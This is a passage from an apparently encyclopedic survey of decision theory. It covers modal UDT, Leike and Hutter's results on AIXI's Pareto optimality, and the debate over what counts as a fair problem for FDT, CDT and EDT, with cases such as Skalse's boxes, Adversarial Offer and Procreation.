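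Modal UDT with PA takes option 2 here. PA proves that option 2 leads to the middling outcome, so the agent would take option 1 only if it found a proof that option 1 leads to something at least that good. If PA also proved that option 1 leads to the worst outcome, the two proofs together would show that the agent doesn't take option 1, which is the condition under which option 1 gives the worst outcome. So if option 1 provably leads to the worst outcome, then it does. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that option 1 leads to the worst outcome, so the agent avoids it.

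Modal UDT loses its evil problem because it lacks a proof, but it loses this one because it finds a misleading proof. It proves "If I take option 1, I get the worst outcome," which is true of this agent only because it never takes option 1. An agent that took option 1 without thinking would get the best outcome. The argument applies only to an agent that uses PA, but Fallenstein noted that one could define a similar problem for stronger axioms.

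### Whether the loser only lacks information

Paul Christiano, another of the people behind FairBot, raised two objections in comments on Fallenstein's work. One was that the evil problem needs the target's exact choice. If the target tossed a coin that the problem couldn't observe, the comparison with B might not catch it, so there might still be an optimal theory among those that randomise.

drnickbone's problem with ten boxes already contained an answer, because there the place of the prize depends only on the target's probabilities, which are fixed in advance, and not on how its coin lands. Three options are enough to make the target miss the prize at least two times in three. With two options, it could still win half the time, which is why the extra options matter.

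Christiano replied that this was a computational trick. To find the prize, the rival has to work out what the UDT agent will do, so it has to think for longer than the UDT agent. If an agent with eleven years to think beats one with ten, that is unsurprising and doesn't show that the winner is wiser. He proposed a weaker standard, under which UDT should do at least as well as any rival once UDT can take the rival's choice into account.

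Fallenstein proved a version of this. For any rival modal theory and any provably extensional problem, modal UDT does at least as well as the rival if it is given true axioms from which it can prove what the rival chooses and what outcome the rival gets. By extensionality, it can then prove that copying the rival's choice would bring the rival's outcome, so its search ends there or at something at least as good. Extra axioms never help the theory that always takes option 1, which is a real difference between it and modal UDT.

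The theorem doesn't resolve drnickbone's Problem 1. Christiano noticed that the trouble returns if Omega simulates a UDT agent that has learned that the CDT agent takes both boxes. Knowing this doesn't help the real UDT agent, because if it copies the CDT agent, so does the simulation, and the opaque box is empty. Fallenstein's theorem requires the agent to know the rival's winnings as well as its choice. If the real and simulated UDT agents both had the axiom "the CDT agent takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000", they could prove that taking both boxes pays $1,001,000, so both would do it. The opaque box would then be empty, the CDT agent would get $1,000, and the axiom would be false.

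So no one can truthfully give that axiom to a UDT agent if Omega simulates the agent with the axiom included. If Omega simulates an agent without it, the axiom can be true, and the better-informed agent takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. Christiano's defence works when the problem is fixed before the agent gets its information, but not when the problem's designer can also respond to that information.

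### Every policy is Pareto optimal

If no theory is best on every fair problem, we might settle for Pareto optimality, a lower standard that a theory meets if no other theory does at least as well on every problem and better on at least one. Barasz and colleagues had already found an obstacle to this. If two modal agents ever treat some modal opponent differently, there is a third modal agent that cooperates with one of them and defects against the other. Their example, TrollBot, cooperates with anyone who provably cooperates with an agent that always defects, so it rewards behaviour that a sensible agent avoids.

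The same standard was important in the theory of AIXI, an ideal learning agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI gives some weight to every environment that a computer program could produce and acts to get the highest expected reward. No computer could run it exactly. Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal across all these environments, which was one of the main reasons for calling it ideal.

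Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that every other policy is Pareto optimal too. A policy here is a rule that gives an action for every possible history of observations and rewards. The rewards lie between 0 and 1, and later ones count for less.

Suppose someone claims that policy R does at least as well as policy Q in every environment and better in at least one. The two policies must differ, so there is some history after which Q takes one action and R takes another. Leike and Hutter construct a "buddy environment" for Q, which produces the observations and rewards of that history whatever the agent does. After that history, it gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes Q's action and 0 forever if it takes any other. Q does better than R in this environment, so the claim is false.

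For example, suppose the first day's reward counts for a half, the second day's for a quarter, and so on. If Q and R first differ on the third day, they earn the same on the first two days, and after that Q collects a total of ¼ and R collects nothing. This holds however foolish Q is. A program for the buddy environment needs only a finite history and a single action, so it exists even if no computer could run Q. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the proof to policies that choose at random.

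Buddy environments are also extensional in spirit, because any agent that takes the favoured action at the crucial moment gets the reward, whatever policy it is following. So excluding identity-based problems would not fix the standard. Every policy would still meet it, including one that never does anything useful, and it would therefore give no reason to prefer AIXI.

One could instead compare weighted average rewards over all environments. AIXI has the highest average if we use the same weights as it does, but Leike and Hutter show that other weights can put it nearly last. They define an environment that gives a reward of 0 forever if the agent's first action is the one AIXI would choose, and 1 forever otherwise. This is a targeted problem like Fallenstein's, with AIXI's first action in the place of B. If that environment has 99.9% of the weight, AIXI averages at most 0.001, while every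 policy that starts with a different action averages at least 0.999. With other weights, doing nothing can score very close to the highest possible average.

Such weights are unnatural, as Leike and Hutter say of the two constructions their results mainly rely on. But nobody has found a principled way to pick out the natural ones. In 2010 Markus Müller looked for weights that would emerge from letting universal computers simulate one another at random, and he found that no stable set exists.

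Only one of the standards they review is nontrivial, achievable, and independent of the choice of weights. It requires an agent's average shortfall from the best achievable reward to approach zero over time in every environment. AIXI fails this test, while BayesExp, an agent that Tor Lattimore designed to explore more, passes it. But to pass, BayesExp has to try actions that it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. An agent can even pass by falling into an inescapable trap, because the best achievable reward there may be close to zero, and the agent soon learns to collect it.

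## Attempts to define a fair problem, 2017 to 2021

Fallenstein proved that no theory does best on every extensional problem, so anyone who claims that a theory wins all the fair problems must define "fair" more narrowly than "extensional". Yudkowsky and Soares needed a narrower definition in 2017 because their main argument for FDT is that its followers end up with more than followers of CDT or EDT.

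### What FDT is supposed to win

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that no decision theory does best in every problem. For example, a mind reader could give $1,000,000 only to people she predicts would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and FDT agents would get nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares set this case aside, along with identity-based problems.

They write that FDT appears superior to CDT and EDT whenever the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the problem at hand. They call such problems fair, though they admit that this definition is informal. More cautiously, they say that some theory may match or beat all its rivals on fair problems if somebody can make fairness precise. As evidence for FDT, they report that they have tried and failed to construct an intuitively fair problem that it loses.

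The words "in the problem at hand" exclude the mind reader, who pays people for what they would do in a different problem. The word "behaviour" excludes a predictor who scans an agent's brain and punishes her for following CDT. Newcomb's problem still counts as fair, because the predictor responds only to a choice. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an agent controls what she does, even if she may have no control over which procedure she uses. They also limit when someone can object that a problem rewards irrationality. The objection may explain why a theory already known to give bad advice does well in one odd case, but it begs the question against a new theory whose rationality is in dispute.

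Behaviour has to include what an agent would do in situations that never arise. In the Mechanical Blackmail case, a blackmailer has a program that will publish a secret and cost the agent $1,000,000. Once it is running, only a payment of $1,000 can stop it. The blackmailer predicts perfectly and runs the program only if she expects the agent to pay. An agent who would refuse is never blackmailed and loses nothing, even though the refusal never happens. If the blackmailer sometimes threatens refusers by mistake, refusing has an expected cost of $1,000,000 times the chance of a mistake, so an agent following functional decision theory (FDT) refuses as long as that chance is below 0.1%. In *Fair problem class*, Yudkowsky (2017) makes this explicit by saying that payoffs in a fair problem depend only on agents' choices and policies, not directly on their algorithms.

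### Replacing a name with "you"

In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a game that causes trouble for their definition of a fair problem. Someone has a copy of Fiona, their FDT agent, and punishes anyone who takes the same action as the copy.

Suppose there are two boxes, and a visitor gets $100 for choosing a different box than a copy of Fiona chooses, and nothing for choosing the same one. Fiona knows the copy will pick whatever she picks, so both boxes are worth nothing to her. Suppose she breaks such ties by taking Left. Carl and Eve get $100 if they know this and take Right. If they don't know it, they may guess wrong, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares say only that Carl and Eve might win.

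The only fact about a visitor that affects the payoff is which box she takes. The game is therefore fair by the letter of the definition, and FDT loses it. Yudkowsky and Soares call it intuitively unfair to Fiona. They suggest comparing her result in "act differently from Fiona" with Carl's result in "act differently from Carl". The table assumes that each agent can work out what the other two would do.

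| Game | Fiona (FDT) | Carl (CDT) | Eve (EDT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act differently from Fiona | $0 | $100 | $100 |
| Act differently from Carl | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Act differently from Eve | $100 | $100 | $0 |
| Act differently from yourself | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Their comparison uses only the results of agents who face their own copies. Those results make up the bottom row, which describes the game with the name replaced by "you". Every predictable agent loses that game, just as Ann and Ben both lost when the predictor forecast whoever was in front of the boxes. An agent with a truly random coin would differ from its copy half the time. The repair therefore turns a targeted problem into an unwinnable one, and Fiona's loss no longer counts against FDT because everyone shares it.

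Replacing the named agent with "you" doesn't always produce a tie. In drnickbone's Problem 1, Omega simulates a TDT agent, and TDT finishes $1,000 behind CDT. If Omega simulates "you" instead, the problem becomes Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, and TDT finishes $999,000 ahead.

No predictable agent can beat an FDT agent on a problem altered in this way. Let f(d, x) again be the payoff to an agent who chooses d when the simulated procedure outputs x. Replacing the name with "you" makes x equal to d for every predictable agent, so each gets f(d, d), and an FDT agent picks the d for which f(d, d) is highest. Her success therefore follows from how the test and the theory are defined. A causal decision theorist holds x fixed when she compares her options, so she has no reason to accept a test that changes x along with d.

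Yudkowsky and Soares say it is unclear how to turn a problem that is unfair to one theory into a matching problem for another in a principled way, or whether a match always exists. Problem 1 shows that a match may not exist. No agent can do better than CDT on the version aimed at CDT, so CDT does not have a loss to match TDT's.

A general rule would also have to specify which names to replace. Omega might say that it simulated Fiona, or an FDT agent, or the last person to enter the room, who happened to be Fiona. Some problems mention another agent for ordinary reasons. If Carl wants to avoid meeting Fiona on a narrow road, he should take the road that she won't take. Replacing her with a copy of Carl would make the problem hopeless, because the copy would choose the same road as he does.

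### Skalse's two boxes

Skalse first supposes that followers of some theory X do at least as well as any other agent on every fair problem. In his counterexample, a transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box is empty if X permits taking it and holds $2,000 otherwise. The agent knows this rule and may take one box.

Skalse assumes that a satisfactory theory always permits at least one option. This assumption excludes a theory that permits only ratifiable choices, since some problems have none. X may then permit only the transparent box, only the opaque box, or either.

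| X permits | Opaque box holds | Follower of X gets | Rival takes | Rival gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the transparent box | $2,000 | $1,000 | Opaque | $2,000 |
| Only the opaque box | $0 | $0 | Transparent | $1,000 |
| Either box | $0 | $1,000 or $0 | Transparent | $1,000 |

When X permits only one box, the rival theory simply recommends the other, and its followers finish $1,000 ahead. When X permits either, the opaque box is empty. A follower of X who takes it with probability p averages $1,000 × (1 − p), while the rival always gets $1,000. A follower who is sure to take the transparent box does as well as the rival, but X also allowed her to do worse, so following X did not guarantee the result. (Skalse's own remark on this case has her taking the opaque box and finding $2,000, which conflicts with his rule. The point works for the transparent box.)

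Amending X doesn't help, because someone can design a new problem that targets the amended theory. It also doesn't help if X gives different advice to agents with different prior beliefs, because whoever fills the boxes can check what X permits for agents with the relevant beliefs.

Skalse considers whether some principle would exclude the problem as unfair. The problem is winnable, because the rival wins it. It is also not identity-based, because the person who fills the boxes does not need to know which theory the visitor follows, and the result depends only on the box the visitor takes.

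The person filling the boxes only has to compute the output of X, so this problem avoids the objection a sceptic could raise against Newcomb's problem, that nobody can forecast a free choice. Skalse says that computing X must be possible if anyone can use X. He assumes that X gives an answer even when the problem's description refers to X. The fixed-point theorem of provability logic guarantees this for theories of the kind that Fallenstein studied.

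Joyce's excuse for two-boxers, that the predictor gives them worse options, doesn't apply to X either. In Skalse's problem, every visitor finds the same amounts in the same boxes, so followers of X have the same options as everyone else and choose a worse one.

We can replace the name here too, so that the opaque box is empty if the visitor's own theory permits taking it. Nobody who follows her theory can then get $2,000, but she can still get $1,000 from the transparent box. An FDT agent takes the transparent box, because the opaque one would be empty if her procedure picked it. A CDT agent has no stable choice. If she is sure that CDT permits only the transparent box, she concludes that the opaque one holds $2,000 and prefers it. If she is sure that CDT permits the opaque box, she concludes that it is empty and prefers the transparent one. She can't consistently call the boxes equally good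 either, because CDT would then permit taking the opaque box, which would make it empty.

### Whether two agents face the same problem

A defender of X might say that its followers and their rivals face different problems. Skalse thinks this could be a satisfactory reply, but it requires an account of when two problems are the same. He distinguishes three kinds of equivalence:

- Two situations are physically equivalent if they have the same states and actions, the actions have the same consequences, and the outcomes have the same values.
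- They are experientially equivalent if the agents observe the same things before they choose.
- They are epistemically equivalent if the agents assign the same probability to every proposition when they choose.

Agents in physically equivalent situations usually see the same things and so have the same beliefs. But in Skalse's problem, a follower of X and her rival see the same boxes and have different beliefs. If she knows that she follows X, her choice is evidence about what X permits, and so about what is in the opaque box, while the rival's choice gives him no evidence about X. Someone who thinks that only epistemically equivalent situations count as the same problem can therefore deny that the rival outperformed her on the same problem. Some of TDT's defenders made much the same point about Problem 1.

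This standard would also affect Newcomb's problem. Suppose an EDT agent and a CDT agent each know which theory they follow, and so can predict their own choices. The EDT agent expects to take one box, so she infers that the opaque box is almost certainly full. The CDT agent expects to take both, so she infers that it is almost certainly empty. Because their beliefs differ, by this standard they face different problems, and we can't compare the EDT agent's $1,000,000 with the CDT agent's $1,000. If the agents can't predict their own choices, they may have the same beliefs, and then we can compare the results. Skalse remarks that some people may find this undesirable.

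The excuse for X has the same limit. If a follower of X doesn't know that she follows X, she may share all her rival's beliefs, and then her loss counts against X after all. It is odd that a theory's record should depend on whether its followers know they follow it.

Either way of excusing Fiona creates a difficulty for FDT's defenders. If they excuse her because her beliefs differ from Carl's, they can no longer cite the winnings of one-boxers who know which theory they follow. If they excuse her by replacing her name with "you", they can still use Newcomb's problem as evidence, but they need the general rule that Yudkowsky and Soares could not supply.

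Skalse also considers the defence that X gives the right advice even though the rival earns more. Good advice often can earn less when an agent lacks information. For example, buying a lottery ticket can be a mistake even if the ticket wins. But here the agent's information logically implies what is in the box. A defender could say instead that X is right to recommend the transparent box because its followers would get nothing if it recommended the opaque one. The rival is presumably also right to take the opaque box, so the rational choice would depend on which theory the agent already follows. Skalse suspects this amounts to saying that followers of the two theories face different problems.

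### Schwarz on what the outcome depends on

Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal, which rejected it. He published parts of his report in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). The draft he read defined fair problems as those in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her "actual and counterfactual behavior" in the problem at hand.

Schwarz asks what kind of dependence this means. If it means that the agent's behaviour is evidence about the outcome, he says, EDT will often do better than FDT. If it means that the outcome would have been different had she behaved differently, causal decision theorists will say that Newcomb's problem is not fair, because the result also depends on the contents of the opaque box, which the agent cannot control. He can vaguely see a reading on which FDT agents do better in the long run on many fair problems,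 but he thinks that reading is tailored to FDT.

He also thinks that which theory does better depends on which people we compare. Suppose a blackmailer who predicts very well, though not perfectly, threatens to ruin someone unless they pay $1. A CDT agent pays and escapes ruin, while an FDT agent may refuse and be ruined. CDT agents therefore do better among people who have received the threat, but FDT agents may do better among people in general, because blackmailers seldom threaten those who would refuse. A commenter replied that an FDT agent can never receive the threat if prediction is perfect, and rarely will if it is nearly perfect.

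Schwarz granted the point about averages but preferred to judge agents by how well they do across a wide range of problems, however they came to face them. He thinks selfish CDT agents usually do better by that test, though he can't prove that it is the better test. So the two sides disagree about where a problem begins. Refusing to pay is a blunder if the problem begins when the threat arrives, but a sensible policy if it begins when the blackmailer decides whom to threaten.

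Another of Schwarz's cases, Procreation, is a targeted problem. A man is sure that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended staying childless, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably. According to Schwarz, FDT therefore tells him to have children. A CDT agent treats his father's choice as settled, stays childless and has a better life.

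*Defending Functional Decision Theory* (2022), by a blogger who writes as Heighn, replies by valuing a childless life at $1,000,000 and a life with children at $100,000. It assumes that FDT's followers have a 99% chance of existing if FDT recommends having children, and a 1% chance otherwise.

| Option | Expected value for an FDT agent | Expected value for a CDT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Have children | $99,000 | $100,000 |
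| Stay childless | $10,000 | $1,000,000 |

Heighn concludes that the FDT agent takes the better of his two options and that the two agents face different problems. Heighn then proposes a fairer version in which the father followed "my very decision procedure", the same replacement Yudkowsky and Soares suggest in their footnote. The FDT agent still has children and averages $99,000. The CDT agent still stays childless, but now his father would have stayed childless too, and the agent's average falls to $10,000. One commenter objected that the agent already exists, so he shouldn't count the chance of not existing.

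In a later exchange, *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #3*, Heighn wrongly said that Procreation punishes people for following FDT and not for any decision that FDT makes. An FDT agent who stayed childless by accident would have the same good life as a CDT agent. The case has the structure of Problem 1, with existence in place of the $1,000,000. Omnizoid said that FDT agents could do better by following CDT, and Heighn answered that the man was choosing whether to have children, not which theory to follow. This argument was still going in 2026.

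### MacAskill's objection and a definition with game trees

The philosopher William MacAskill raises a related objection in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). He finds that Yudkowsky and Soares use several measures of success, including the average over repeated meetings with one problem and what an agent would receive in situations she is not in. He thinks they most often judge a theory by how well an agent who follows it would do over her lifetime. He objects that this depends on the world she lives in. In a world where people burn FDT agents at the stake, he would hope that his daughter followed any other theory.

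Restricting the comparison to fair problems is supposed to exclude problems that punish one named procedure. MacAskill answers that Yudkowsky and Soares can't say which problems are fair or why that class matters. He thinks that even with a definition, it would beg the question to say that FDT does better in the classic cases. A causal decision theorist holds that two-boxing has the higher expected utility in Newcomb's problem, and the dispute is about the right way to calculate expected utility.

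Abram Demski, who had commented on a draft of the critique, agreed in the discussion below it that the FDT paper should have given a setting in which fairness is rigorously defined. He proposed judging a plan by its average payoff under the prior, meaning the problem's starting probabilities, before the agent observes anything.

MacAskill thought this gave absurd results. Suppose someone at first thinks he prefers avocado sandwiches to hummus, then tastes both and finds he prefers hummus. Judged by his prior, he should still choose avocado. Demski replied that a plan can specify a response to each thing the agent might learn. The plan "take whichever you turn out to like" does better under the prior than "always take avocado", so the example is no objection. The blackmail case is harder, because the plan with the best average requires an agent who has received the threat to refuse.

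Demski uses one-player games drawn as trees. At each point in the tree, either chance or the player decides what happens next. If the player can't tell two points apart, her plan must do the same at both. Newcomb's problem with a perfect simulation has two such points, one inside the simulation and one in front of the real boxes. The plan "one box" leads to $1,000,000, and "both boxes" leads to $1,000. Demski says these trees can't represent an unfair problem, so there is no need to define fairness separately.

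In the game "act differently from Fiona", Fiona's tree contains her choice twice, once for the copy and once for her, so every predictable plan leads to $0. In Carl's tree, the copy's choice is already fixed, and taking Right leads to $100. Each of them has made the best plan for a different tree, so no theory has lost to another. This serves as the missing replacement rule, but it counts the game as two problems, as Skalse's epistemic standard did. Newcomb's problem remains a single problem because every agent who faces the predictor has the same tree.

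A causal decision theorist can still object that Demski's measure favors the plan that was best at the start, while she wants the choice that is best from the point she has reached. Demski acknowledged that his setting does not cover multiplayer games, or agents who are unsure about the results of their own calculations. The FDT paper's harder examples involve these conditions.

Demski also thought that the theories are not on an equal footing because CDT and EDT agents who could choose a decision procedure for later problems would choose FDT in many of the cases the paper discusses, whereas FDT agents would keep FDT. This holds for Newcomb's problem but not always for targeted problems, since a TDT agent who expects to face Problem 1 may want to switch to CDT.

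Even a definition that looks only at choices and predictions of choices can fail when the predictor has limited computing power. In a variant of Newcomb's problem called Agent Simulates Predictor, the predictor can reliably forecast only agents below some level of complexity. Two agents who both take one box may then get different amounts because one of them was too complicated to forecast. In *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem*, a discussion on LessWrong, one participant said he had defined three basically equivalent classes of fair problem for UDT: one-player game trees, formulas in provability logic, and programs that can consult an oracle to learn whether other programs ever finish running. None of these includes Agent Simulates Predictor, and he had found no such class for ordinary programs.

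Another participant thought the problem would be fair if it were played over a long series of rounds. The predictor would learn from earlier rounds what an agent tends to do, and after that only the agent's policy would matter, however complicated her program was. A third doubted that anyone needed a class of fair problems, and suspected that defining one would serve mainly to justify not solving the problems left out. He preferred to look for the theory with the best trade-offs on the problems agents will actually face. The original questioner replied that such definitions had already been useful, since one class of fair problems had led to CDT and another to TDT.

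## Which losses count against a theory, 2018 to 2026

No definition of a fair problem won general agreement, so some writers proposed counting only what an agent gives away and ignoring what she fails to win. Yudkowsky and Soares had claimed in 2017 that someone could exploit CDT's behaviour in Death in Damascus to drain a causal decision theorist of money. Oesterheld and Conitzer built a problem in which a causal decision theorist gives money away. They thought this loss would be harder to excuse than the one in Newcomb's problem, where a two-boxer can say that she never had the million. She also expects the opaque box to be empty, so she would never pay more than $1,000 to play.

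### Paying a dollar for a box that is probably empty

In their problem, Adversarial Offer, a seller puts two closed boxes on sale for $1 each, and a buyer may take one or neither. The day before, the seller predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box that she expected him not to buy. Both of them think her prediction has a 75% chance of being right, and the buyer has no coin that she can't foresee. Whichever box he buys, it holds $3 only if she was wrong, so on average he gets:

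0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

Declining costs nothing, and an EDT or FDT agent declines.

A CDT agent treats the contents of the boxes as fixed. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities he gives to her having predicted that he would buy box 1 and box 2, and p₀ the probability that she predicted he would buy neither. Box 1 holds money with probability p₀ + p₂, and box 2 with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them must be a half or more. That box is worth at least:

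0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50

So he buys it. As soon as he has paid, he agrees with the seller that it is probably empty.

A causal decision theorist might reject the figure of −$0.25, because the two sides disagree about how to calculate averages. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore add a step that makes him lose money for certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will sell the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale if he pays her $0.20. The buyer treats his Tuesday choice like any other uncertain event. He expects to buy a box that is probably empty and to lose $0.25 on average, so he pays. He could have kept all his money by refusing the offer and buying nothing on Tuesday. An EDT agent who knew that he would be following CDT by Tuesday would also pay on Monday.

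Oesterheld and Conitzer note that identity-based problems give no general recipe for making a theory's followers lose money they could have kept. The same is true of targeted problems. Suppose the game "act differently from Fiona" costs $1 to enter and visitors may leave without playing. Fiona knows that any box she bought would be empty, so she keeps her dollar and leaves. Carl pays $1 and wins $100. Fiona finishes $99 behind him but has lost nothing. A designer can always arrange for others to win more, but as long as leaving is free, an agent who can work out the results of following her theory will not enter a game that would lose her money.

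An agent can still lose voluntarily because her theory gives bad advice, for example if it tells her always to buy the left box. CDT's advice also leads to a voluntary loss in Adversarial Offer. The seller only has to predict what the buyer will do and does not need to know that he follows CDT.

The test can also count against FDT. In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) imagines that everyone falls into a deep sleep. A predictor who is right 99.9% of the time wakes a person only if he expects her to cut off her leg, for no benefit, thirty years later. Waking is very good for her. Thirty years after waking, an FDT agent cuts off her leg, although she would lose nothing by keeping it. If the problem starts at that moment, her loss is voluntary. If it starts before the sleep, she woke because the predictor expected her to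 cut off her leg, and most people who would refuse to do so never woke. The buyer who pays $0.20 has no similar defence, because wherever we start the problem, he does worse than someone who buys nothing.

### Replies on behalf of CDT

A causal decision theorist could deny that anyone can predict him well enough. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that the seller needs to predict only slightly better than chance. If she is right 51% of the time, she can profit by putting any amount between $2 and about $2.04 in the boxes instead of $3. People are usually at least that predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite a website whose program had played about 2.2 million rounds of rock-paper-scissors against human visitors by October 2020 and had reportedly won 61% more often than it lost.

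A buyer with a truly random coin would find $3 half the time and make $0.50 on average. But under CDT, using the coin is never better than picking a box directly, and it is equally good only when he values the boxes equally, so a CDT buyer who breaks ties alphabetically still loses. The seller could also watch him and empty both boxes if he tossed a coin. Tossing would then cause him to find nothing, so a CDT buyer would pick a box as before.

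Solomon gives a general reply when discussing the Frustrater, the similar case with a $40 envelope. People who choose a box in that case average less than $40, but causal decision theorists already refuse to act on such evidence in Newcomb's problem. This reply covers the average loss of $0.25 but not the $0.20 that the buyer loses whatever the boxes contain.

In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz denies that CDT recommends buying a box. His version of CDT requires a choice to be ratifiable, and no choice here is. A buyer about to take box 1 thinks it is probably empty and prefers box 2. If he is about to decline, he thinks both boxes are probably full, so buying one looks at least $1.25 better. He should therefore remain undecided. If the seller can't predict how this indecision will end, the buyer makes a profit on average, does better than an EDT agent and has no reason to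 pay the $0.20.

If the seller can foresee what breaks a tie, even indecision is unstable, as with Ahmed's coin. Schwarz thinks that buying nothing is intuitively better than buying a box, though he would understand someone who said that no option is either permitted or forbidden. In that case, paying $0.20 would make sense for a buyer who knows he will foolishly buy a box. Schwarz's defence works against a seller who can't foresee what breaks a tie, but Oesterheld and Conitzer stipulate that she can. Against her, his version of CDT no longer requires the buyer to lose money, but it doesn't forbid it.

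Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest a way to change CDT so that the buyer declines both boxes. He considers several sets of odds instead of one, including some on which box 1 is probably empty and some on which box 2 is. He then judges each option by the odds that are worst for it. Both boxes look like bad purchases, so he declines. He still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because that is $1,000 better on any odds. The drawback is that even when he is sure he will decline, and so has good evidence that both boxes are full, he must still consider the odds on which one is probably empty.

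Sometimes it is less clear whether a loss is voluntary. Schwarz discusses a case from Dmitri Gallow (2021) in which an agent takes one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one in the cycle. A predictor has put $0 in the box the agent is expected to end up with, $100 in the box after it and a debt of $100 in the box before it. Whichever box a CDT agent holds, the next one is worth $100 more, so she pays to swap. If the predictor never errs, she always loses $60, while an agent who keeps her first box breaks even. Schwarz compares this to Newcomb's problem, because a CDT agent who took A already holds a $100 debt when she gets the chance to swap, unlike an EDT agent who took A. But he grants that the CDT agent would have done better, even in causal terms, to take B at the start and keep it.

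### Judging theories by their success

Greene proposes judging a decision theory as pharmacists judge a drug, by what happens to the people who take it. The experiments are imaginary, and their results follow from the description of the problem, but the experimenter still has to decide what to vary. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxers do better if only the choice varies and the prediction stays fixed. One-boxers usually do better if the theory people follow varies before the prediction is made. Greene thinks the real disagreement about Newcomb's problem is over which of these to vary, and he prefers to vary the theory because he finds it odd to regard rationality as a handicap. According to a review of *Newcomb's Problem*, the 2018 volume that contains his essay, most of its contributors take the orthodox view that rationality applies primarily to choices.

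The comparison with drugs helps to answer Bentham's Bulldog's objection that success can't favour FDT, because EDT agents smoke less in the smoking lesion and so are healthier on average. In Greene's experiment, the lesion forms independently of the theory an agent follows, so EDT agents get it as often as everyone else and only miss the pleasure of smoking.

Greene limits the experiments to agents who have accurate beliefs and unlimited ability to calculate. He also requires that the conditions for reward and punishment not refer essentially to the theory the agent uses. A demon who kills everyone who uses CDT therefore doesn't count against CDT, just as poisoning the patients who took a flu drug doesn't show that the drug is ineffective. Death in Damascus favours no theory, because nearly everyone dies. When one city is more pleasant than the other, the test favours theories that recommend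 going there, and when Ahmed's coin is for sale, it favours theories that recommend buying it.

Greene's condition excludes drnickbone's Discrimination, where Omega checks whether the visitor runs TDT. But the condition, read literally, doesn't exclude Problem 1 or Skalse's boxes, because nobody there checks which theory the visitor follows. Greene also says the experiment should begin when the agent can adopt a theory. If the prediction happened before she was born, he thinks the experiment would measure the success of whatever produced her, not of her reasoning. So a TDT agent can't defend herself by saying a different theory would have changed the result of Omega's simulation, unless her adopting it could have affected the simulation.

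Greene finds no existing theory that fully satisfies his test. The philosopher Edward McClennen had proposed that agents should keep to plans they have made. But in the usual version of Newcomb's problem, the agent hears of the predictor only after the prediction, so she has no plan to keep and takes both boxes. Christopher Meacham proposed following the strategy one would have chosen before having any evidence. On a causal reading, that strategy depends on how likely the agent would then have thought it that the prediction had not yet been made. If that probability is below about 0.1% and the predictor is nearly perfect, she should take both boxes. Greene thinks FDT may solve this problem.

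He suspects that no theory does best in every experiment that meets his conditions. If so, the ranking depends on which problems we include and how much weight each gets. For agents with limited time, he says the better theories are those with the best weighted average over a chosen set of problems.

### Weighing problems by how often agents meet them

One could weight each problem by how likely agents are to face it. The participant in the LessWrong discussion of Agent Simulates Predictor who doubted that anyone needed a class of fair problems took this view, and he defended keeping that problem by comparing it to bargaining. Suppose a person and a UDT agent each write down a number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each gets the number of dollars they wrote down, and otherwise neither gets anything. The person knows the agent can predict him, so he writes 9. The agent foresees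 this and writes 1. The agent does worse because it is the better predictor, and people who bargain may face similar situations.

The questioner suspected that doing well on such problems would mean doing badly on others. The participant answered that if a different theory did well on each kind, someone could combine them into a theory that identifies the kind of problem it faces and applies the right one. This might work for a fixed list of problems, but it can't handle every targeted problem, because Fallenstein's construction can also be aimed at the combined theory. Anyone who weighs problems by likelihood can accept this and still ask how often people fill boxes by looking up what a theory recommends.

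Oesterheld and Conitzer give a reason to think that voluntary losses would be more common than other kinds. If nobody ever meets Newcomb's predictor, two-boxing loses almost no money in practice, and causal decision theorists can ignore the problem. But anyone who can predict causal decision theorists slightly better than chance can make money by selling them boxes, and so has an incentive to offer them. Whoever sets up Problem 1 or Skalse's boxes gives money away, so nobody has the same incentive to create those problems.

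If we weigh losses only by how likely they are, identity-based losses also count. Bentham's Bulldog points out that academic philosophers think people who adopt FDT are silly, which makes those people sad, and that he would lose utility by adopting FDT because he enjoys arguing with its supporters. Unlike most cases in this debate, these actually happen. A theory's merit would then depend partly on what other people think of it, as in MacAskill's example of a world that burns FDT agents at the stake. To avoid this, we would have to exclude identity-based problems before weighing the rest, which requires at least part of a definition of fairness.

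### Newcomb's Revenge and its mirror image

Bentham's Bulldog also describes a predictor who puts $1,000,000 in a box only if he expects the agent to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares had set the same case aside in 2017 because the money depends on behaviour in a different problem. Bentham's Bulldog replies that Newcomb's problem is unfair in the same way, since it also ties the money to the agent's judgment about a decision problem. Like MacAskill, he thinks FDT's supporters beg the question when they compare only the winnings that their own theory counts as relevant.

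He also distinguishes useful dispositions from rational choices. In blackmail cases, he grants that it is better to be someone who would refuse, but thinks a person who has already been threatened should pay.

A defender of FDT replied on LessWrong in *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, calling the case Newcomb's Revenge. In this version, a predictor called Omicron offers a further $1,000, which the agent can take or leave.

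| | Would take one box in Newcomb's problem | Would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the $1,000 now | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Takes the $1,000 now | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

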